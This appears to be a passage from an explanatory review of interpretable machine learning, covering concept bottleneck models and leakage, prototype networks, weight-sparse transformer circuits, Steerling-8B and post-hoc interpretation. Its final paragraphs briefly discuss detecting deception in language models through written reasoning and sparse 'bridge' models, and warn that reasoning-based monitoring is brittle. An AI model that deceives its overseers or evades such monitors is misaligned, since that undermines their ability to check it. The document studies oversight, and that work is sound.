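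This evidence is weaker than a controlled experiment, because no comparison team looked for the flaw without the weights. In a fair test, the organisers would plant several faults in copies of an additive model and randomly choose half the auditors to see the curves. The other half could only submit invented cases and look at the predictions. The organisers would count the faults each auditor found in a day, and the false alarms. None of the experiments above did this with people. GPT-6 Astra found planted faults in neural networks, which suggests that auditors without the curves might do better than defenders of readable models expect, if they had similar software.

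Good examples support showing a model to auditors, but there is little experimental support for showing it to lay users during each decision. It is still unclear whether experts should see it when making decisions in their own field. An organisation can therefore choose a readable model for its auditors and decide separately what to show users. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest asking for the user's own estimate first, flagging unusual cases, and hiding the model's workings until the user asks for them. Their third and fourth experiments give some support to the first two ideas, but they did not test the last one.

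A hospital can't hide a points score from nurses who add it up by hand. But it could print a short list of relevant facts that the score ignores on the card, such as whether a carer has just moved out, and test whether nurses with that card adjust the risk estimate more sensibly than nurses with the ordinary card.

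## Building readable structure into neural networks

Points scores, rule lists and additive curves need features that already mean something, such as age or the number of past admissions. Image and language models start from pixels and word fragments, which mean very little individually, so even a neural additive model doesn't help. Researchers have instead tried to make only one part of a larger network readable, and the result's usefulness depends on which part they choose.

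### Predicting through named concepts

In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Koh, Nguyen and colleagues divided an image model into two parts. The first is an ordinary neural network that looks at a picture, such as an x-ray of a knee, and scores it on named concepts, such as bone spurs. The second predicts the outcome from those scores alone:

image → concept scores → prediction

The second part can be as simple as a logistic regression. Suppose a model for severe arthritis has a baseline of −1.5 in log-odds, a weight of 2 on bone spurs and a weight of 1.5 on a narrowed joint. The network gives one x-ray a score of 0.2 for bone spurs and 0.8 for narrowing. The log-odds are −1.5 + 0.4 + 1.2 = 0.1, which is a probability of 0.52. If a radiologist clearly sees bone spurs and changes the 0.2 to 1, the probability rises to 0.85.

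Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections on knee x-rays by replacing predicted concepts with the true ones. Correcting two concepts per patient cut the typical error in the severity grade from over 0.4 to about 0.3. A doctor can't correct an ordinary image network this way, because none of its internal numbers represents bone spurs.

A reader can follow everything from the concept scores onwards, but the network that produces the scores is as opaque as any other, so nobody can tell from the model's structure why it gave this knee 0.2 for bone spurs. People must also label the concepts in the training images, and the model can miss anything important that they didn't label.

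### Leakage

A concept score can carry more information than its name suggests, a problem known as *leakage*. Suppose that a model has one concept, "yellow belly", and must tell apart two species of bird that both have yellow bellies. If both parts of the model train together, the first can learn to give species A a score of 0.90 and species B a score of 0.94. The second part can then calculate the log-odds of species B as 100 × (score − 0.92):

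| Bird | Score for "yellow belly" | Log-odds of species B | Probability of species B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species A | 0.90 | −2 | 0.12 |
| Species B | 0.94 | +2 | 0.88 |
| Either, after a person sets the score to 1 | 1.00 | +8 | over 0.99 |

The model classifies most birds correctly, but its accuracy has nothing to do with belly colour. Somebody who reads the scores will correctly conclude that both birds have yellow bellies, but this does not explain the model's predictions. Correcting the score makes the predictions worse, because the model then becomes almost certain that every bird belongs to species B.

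Leakage can occur even when the two parts are trained separately. Mahinpei and colleagues (2021) trained a model to tell odd digits from even ones using only the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5", on images that contained neither digit. The model still did much better than chance, because the small probability a network assigns to a 7 being a 4 depends on the shape of the 7.

The best protection against leakage is to train the second part on the true labels, which are always 0 or 1, so it never learns to use small differences between scores. This can reduce accuracy. On a data set of 200 bird species, Koh and colleagues got about 76% right with separate training, 80% with joint training, and 82.5% with an ordinary network. Some of the accuracy of joint training may therefore come from leakage.

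*Concept embedding* models, introduced in 2022, recover accuracy by representing each concept with a list of numbers instead of one score, but the extra numbers leave more room for hidden information. In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025), Parisini and colleagues proposed two measures of leakage, one for information about the outcome and one for information about other concepts. They found both kinds in concept embedding models. The measures also predicted how a model would respond when somebody corrected its concepts, so a builder can check them before relying on corrections.

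Recent designs often add a channel for information that the named concepts miss. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, trace this idea to image generators from 2024 and list later uses in protein models (2025) and in predicting changes to single cells (2026). The extra channel makes the network less likely to encode other information under a concept's name, but a reader then has to find out how much the predictions depend on that channel.

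### Comparing an image with past examples

A prototype network needs no concept labels. In *This Looks Like That* (2019), Chen, Li and colleagues, including Rudin, built one that recognises birds by comparing parts of a new photograph with parts of training photographs. It works in four steps:

1. A neural network turns each patch of the photograph into a list of numbers.
2. The model compares every patch with its stored prototypes, each of which is the list of numbers for a patch of some training image.
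3. For each prototype, it keeps the similarity of the best-matching patch.
4. It multiplies the similarities by fixed weights and adds them up to get a score for each species.

A reader can look at the matching patches side by side and check the sum. Chen and colleagues report that the design was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks. But the reader can't see why the network rated two patches as similar, because it compares them using lists of numbers it learned in training. The reader may assume that the throat colour matched when the network was responding to texture or lighting.

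Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) demonstrated the difference in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*. They made a prototype of a bird's head match the belly of a bird in a photograph by changing the photograph in ways people could hardly see. Image compression, which people also barely notice, could change the similarities. In *HIVE* (2022), Kim, Meister and colleagues asked people to rate the similarity of matched patches, and found that their ratings differed from the network's similarity scores. Participants also tended to believe predictions that came with explanations, even when the predictions were wrong. Each explanation described the sum accurately, but people misunderstood what the terms of the sum meant. The usual complaint about post-hoc explanations, that they may not match what the model computes, therefore doesn't apply here.

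Prototypes can still help people repair a model. If a skin cancer model has a prototype that shows a ruler or a patch of hair, a doctor can see that something is wrong. Removing the prototype used to require slow retraining that might not solve the problem. Donnelly, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, compute a set of prototype models with nearly equal accuracy on the training data, so a user can reject a prototype and almost immediately get a good model without it. They tested this on a bird model with a planted bias and on a skin cancer model. The method can't reveal a prototype that looks sensible but matches for the wrong reason.

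A 2026 design called PRISM also builds its predictions from prototypes, each tied to a group of similar training examples. Madsen and colleagues report that looking up the examples related to a prediction is about 500 times faster with PRISM than with methods that estimate each example's influence.

### Language models with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make the inside of a language model readable, rather than its last step. Each neuron in an ordinary network connects to thousands of others and seems to take part in many unrelated tasks. The researchers removed almost all of these connections by setting all but the largest weights in each part of the model to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is not zero.

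The models are small transformers, the kind of network behind most language models. They predict the next token (a word, symbol or fragment) in Python code. A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called channels, for each token. Some layers contain neurons that combine the channels of a single token. Others contain *attention heads*, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones.

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether to end a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task they looked for the smallest *circuit*, meaning a part of the model that can still do the task when everything outside it is frozen at its average value. Each circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.86 on the right answer. Circuits in a sparse model had about one sixteenth as many connections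 as those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

The circuit for closing quotation marks has 12 nodes (neurons or channels) and nine connections. First, two neurons in an early layer respond to the opening mark:

| Token | "Is it a quotation mark?" | "Which type?" |
|---|---|---|
| Opening double quote | Positive | Positive |
| Opening single quote | Positive | Negative |

Ten layers later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal from there to the last token. If the copied value is positive, the model predicts a double quote, and if it is negative, a single quote. A reader can check this algorithm step by step, much like a short rule list. Performance on the task drops sharply when a circuit's nodes are frozen and the rest of the network is left running, so the model does depend on those nodes.

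The circuit doesn't describe everything its parts do. Its four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses only nine of them. Gao and colleagues found that some of the nodes keep exactly the same meaning throughout the training data, but others don't.

### Predicting a failure from a circuit

Another task is to close a Python list with one square bracket, or two if the list is inside another list. One attention head detects opening brackets and averages that signal over all the tokens so far. A second head outputs two closing brackets if the average is above a threshold.

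An average is a poor way to count opening brackets because it falls as the list gets longer. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. After ten tokens, a simple list with one opening bracket has an average of 0.1 and a nested list with two has an average of 0.2, so the model closes both correctly. But after 40 tokens, the nested list has an average of only 0.05, so the model is likely to close it incorrectly with a single bracket.

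Gao and colleagues predicted this failure from the circuit and then confirmed it in the complete model. The model failed to close nested lists more often as lists got longer. They also made it wrongly predict two closing brackets for a simple list by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before the list. Long lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability, so the fault was not limited to sparse models.

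This is strong evidence that the explanation is right, because the circuit predicted mistakes that nobody had used to find it. But Gao and colleagues interpreted only three circuits by hand, including the bracket counter, and chose them because they looked simple. Each took a researcher about a day. They could only partly explain the third, which tracks whether a variable is a set or a piece of text. Even the bracket counter's six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and Gao and colleagues think the circuit would be hard to trace without knowing the task in advance.

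A sparse model also needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as an ordinary model of the same ability, both to train and to run, partly because computer chips handle scattered nonzero weights badly. Gao and colleagues have not managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable, and they think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. In a forum post with the same title as the paper, Leo Gao (leogao, 2025) gives the more modest aim of completely understanding a model perhaps as capable as GPT-3, which dates from 2020.

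### Whether the circuits belong to the model

A later replication casts doubt on the method used to find circuits. Using models trained on simple stories, it usually found smaller circuits in sparse models than in ordinary ones, as Gao and colleagues had. But the same search also found circuits for a nonsense task that the model had no reason to be able to do. The task was to follow a clause about a man with "is" and a clause about a woman with "when". A circuit of about 30 nodes did this correctly more than 95% of the time, while a sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", took about ten nodes.

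This is possible because the search can switch off any combination of nodes. In a large network, some combination will often produce the desired answers even if the complete network never calculates them that way. In one circuit, a node's value differed between questions and statements, but in the complete model it showed no such pattern.

In another task, the model had to complete sentences such as "when Rita was at the store, Leo urged" with "her", the pronoun that matches the first name. In every example used for the search, the two people were of opposite sexes, so a circuit could also succeed by giving the pronoun opposite to the second name. The search often found this shortcut. When both people were of the same sex, the shortcut gave the wrong answer, while the complete model was right 81% of the time. The model must therefore have been using another method, and a reader of the circuit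 would have misunderstood how the model worked.

The replication mostly set unused nodes to zero instead of their average, which gives smaller circuits that may be less faithful. Its results are stronger evidence against the search for circuits than against sparse training. They don't overturn the explanation of the bracket counter, because Gao and colleagues tested that explanation's predictions on the complete model. A small circuit that does well on the examples used to find it has not passed such a test. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that freezing nodes at their average is an imperfect check.

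One way to avoid the problem is to skip the search and explain single weights wherever they matter in the training data. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026) describes a system in which a language model writes a short explanation of when a given weight matters, then tests it on new text. The system found good explanations for 17% to 35% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models, compared with 5% to 9% in two ordinary ones, so sparse training does make weights easier to read. But at least 65% of the nonzero weights in each sparse model remained unexplained, and understanding weights one at a time doesn't explain how thousands of them work together.

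### Steerling-8B, a language model with named concepts

The company Guide Labs has applied the concept bottleneck to a much larger language model, Steerling-8B, which has about eight billion weights. To create a list of concepts, its developers had a language model attach about 500 million short tags to passages of text, grouped similar tags, and had the language model name each group. This produced 33,732 concepts, including topics, tones and references to groups of people. A smaller model then marked which concepts appeared in each passage of the training text.

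Steerling hides some of the tokens in a passage and learns to fill them in. A transformer with 32 layers reads the visible text and produces a list of 4,096 numbers for each position, called the hidden state h. An ordinary model would calculate its output directly from h. Steerling first divides h into three parts:

h = (sum of named concepts) + (sum of unnamed concepts) + remainder

Each concept has a fixed list of 4,096 numbers, which the model multiplies by the concept's score at that position. In addition to the named concepts, the model learns 101,196 unnamed ones on its own during training. The remainder is whatever the sums over the named and unnamed concepts don't reproduce.

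The output step is linear, so every candidate token's score is also a sum of three parts. With invented numbers:

| Source | Contribution to the score of "court" |
|---|---|
| "Constitutional law" | +1.5 |
| Other named concepts | +0.6 |
| Unnamed concepts | +1.2 |
| Remainder | +0.4 |
| Total | 3.7 |

This split is exact. A reader can see why the model preferred "court" to "judge" by making the same table for "judge" and comparing the two. At most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts are active at each position, so even the full table is manageable. A user can also strengthen or weaken a concept to change what the model writes, which Guide Labs calls steering.

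Only this last step is readable. The 32 layers that calculate the concept scores are opaque, so the table can show that "constitutional law" favoured "court" but not why the model thought the passage was about constitutional law. Madsen and colleagues accept this limit, promising answers to certain questions about an output without claiming that people can understand the whole model.

Guide Labs offers two other kinds of explanation, which don't come from the exact split. One estimates which words of the prompt mattered by comparing them with hidden tokens, a sensible comparison for Steerling because hidden tokens appeared throughout its training. The other finds similar passages in the training data. Guide Labs' release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), describes this as showing which training data "drove the output", but Madsen and colleagues write that the method measures only similarity,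 not causation.

### How much the named concepts explain

The value of an exact split depends on how much of the output the named concepts account for and whether their names are right. Exactness alone is easy to achieve. Anyone can subtract any list of numbers from an ordinary model's hidden state, call the list "constitutional law", and call the rest the remainder, and the parts will always add up to the total. Steerling's three parts likewise add up to the hidden state that the transformer produced.

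Madsen and colleagues report a "concept contribution" of 0.876 for the main version of the model. This is the average share of the output that comes from concepts, ignoring the signs of the contributions. It counts named and unnamed concepts together, so it doesn't show how much a person could read. Ignoring the signs can also make the share misleading. If the named concepts contribute +5 to a token's score, the unnamed ones −5 and the remainder +1, the concept contribution is 10/11, or 91%, but the final score is +1, the same as the remainder alone.

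Tests that remove the remainder give mixed results. Guide Labs found that removing it from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. But when Madsen and colleagues trained a smaller model without a remainder from the start, it did clearly worse, scoring about 31% on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, compared with 36% for a model with one. They therefore kept the remainder in Steerling. The finished model may need it less because the remainder was randomly switched off some of the time during training. Neither test removed the unnamed concepts, which could still account for much of the model's performance.

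Many different mixtures of concepts can also add up to the same hidden state, because there are 33,732 concepts and a hidden state has only 4,096 numbers. The hospital's two instruments had the same problem, since models with very different weights made the same predictions. Steerling's training favours mixtures that match the labels, but we can't tell from the exact arithmetic whether the resulting mixture is the right one.

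### Whether the names can be trusted

The concepts' contributions are part of the sum that produces the model's output. A short forum post, also called *Steerling-8B*, is therefore not quite right, as stated, to object that training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable without the concepts affecting its decisions. The more serious worry is leakage, as when a concept called "sports" also carries information about gender, an example from Madsen and colleagues. The table would show the concept's effect correctly, but under an incomplete name.

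For much of the training, the researchers often replaced the model's predicted concept scores with the true labels before calculating the output, which reduced the benefit of encoding hidden information in the scores. In an experiment on a smaller model, they phased out the true labels completely during the main stage of training, and the concepts matched their names much less well. A language model that compared each name with the words the concept promoted gave an average rating of about 2.6 out of 5, instead of 3.7. Ordinary benchmarks would not have revealed this problem, because the model's abilities did not change.

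Steerling itself scored 3.77 on this test, even though the last stage of its training did phase out the true labels. Guide Labs also reports that the model detects named concepts in new text with an AUC of 0.962. These results suggest that most names are roughly right. They can't rule out that a concept also carries something its name leaves out, because both tests check only for what the name leads people to expect.

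Madsen and colleagues also had eight people rate how well different names fitted lists of words typical of 34 concepts. Names written by the language model averaged 3.98 out of 5, names written by other people 3.50, and names of related but different concepts 2.72 or less. The language model's names therefore make sense for the text that defined the concepts, but the ratings don't measure what the trained model uses the concepts for.

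Steering is a more direct test, since strengthening a concept ought to make the model write about it. After the main stage of training, about a third of the concepts did not respond, however strongly the researchers pushed them. Special training then raised the score from 1.02 to 1.15 on a scale of 0 to 2 that combines the presence of the concept with the quality of the text. Before that training, describing the concept in the prompt had scored 1.16. Concepts that respond to steering are useful controls, but the training could have made them respond without making them a better guide to why the model writes what it does when nobody is steering it.

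### What the design costs

Madsen and colleagues trained many small models with and without concepts and compared how the error fell as computing increased. They conclude that the concepts add a "small, fixed" penalty that doesn't grow with model size. The extra parts also make up a smaller share of larger models, falling from 89% of a model with about ten million other weights to 4% of Steerling.

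The evidence for a fixed performance penalty covers a narrower range than the paper's "three orders of magnitude" suggests. The planned amounts of computation at which both kinds of model were trained run from 10¹⁹ to 10²⁰ calculations, a factor of ten. Steerling's training used about 760 times the larger amount. Its error was 2.72, somewhat worse than the 2.61 predicted from the small models. Training an identical model without concepts on the same text would allow the penalty to be measured directly.

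Madsen and colleagues instead compare Steerling with models from other developers:

| Type of model | Steerling | Other models | Average of the others | Steerling's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, seven tests | 51.6% | 48.2% to 67.3% | 57.8% | 11% |
| Trained to follow instructions, six tests | 33.6% | 27.9% to 55.4% | 45.4% | 26% |

The shortfall of roughly 10% that Madsen and colleagues emphasise applies to Steerling's base model. The gap is much wider for the version that follows instructions, which is the kind most people use. The models it was compared with used 2 to 16 times as much computing in training, so readability can't explain the whole gap. Steerling also had too little mathematics and code in its main training data, and its training hid too many tokens at a time. However, the comparison models all date from early 2025 or earlier, and the best models of late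 2026 are far more capable. Steerling shows that a readable last step is possible in a useful language model, but whether the loss in performance would stay small in a leading model is still a guess.

### Readable design or interpretation after training

Madsen and colleagues argue that ordinary training does not encourage a structure that people can read, so methods applied afterwards look for a structure that may not exist. For example, a *probe*, a small model trained to detect a concept in a network's hidden state, can show that the information is there, but not that the network uses it. *Sparse autoencoders*, which break hidden states down into many simpler features, can find different features when they start from different random numbers. A model's written reasoning may also differ from the process that produced its answer.

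These weaknesses are real, and Steerling avoids only some of them. Its named concepts do take part in producing the output, which a probe cannot show. Because the list of names is fixed in advance, two training runs will also have the same concepts, though they may use them differently. To find out why a concept became active, a researcher still has to study an ordinary opaque transformer with the methods that Madsen and colleagues criticise.

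Research on ordinary models supports part of their argument. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* calculates the direct connections between tokens, features and outputs in a single-layer transformer. Some large connections turned out to be useless, so reading the largest weights first would be misleading. For example, the strongest direct connection from the token "IN" favours "utions" as the next token, even though "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data.

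The same study also shows that ranking connections by their effect on the output can remove much of the confusion. The ranking put "utions" far down the list, and deleting the least effective 70% of connections barely changed the model's performance. But the connections that helped the model still outnumbered the weights in the original network. A tiny ordinary model may therefore be too complicated to read in full, even after researchers separate the useful parts from the noise.

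Interpretation after training has the great advantage of working on the models people already use. A company can't add named concepts to a finished model without at least training it further, and few would use 100 times as much computation to get sparse weights. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) presents sparse training as a complement to the analysis of ordinary models. It also says the written reasoning of current models is immediately useful for spotting behaviour such as deception, but warns that relying on it fully is a brittle strategy that may stop working over time.

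Gao and colleagues have tried to combine the two approaches by training a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate each model's internal numbers into the other's. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change across, the ordinary model became much more likely to output a single quote after a double one. They suggest doing the same for narrow but important behaviour, such as deception, which would take far less computation than making a sparse copy of the whole model. The sparse model would then be an explanation of another model, so researchers would have to check its fidelity, as with any post-hoc explanation.
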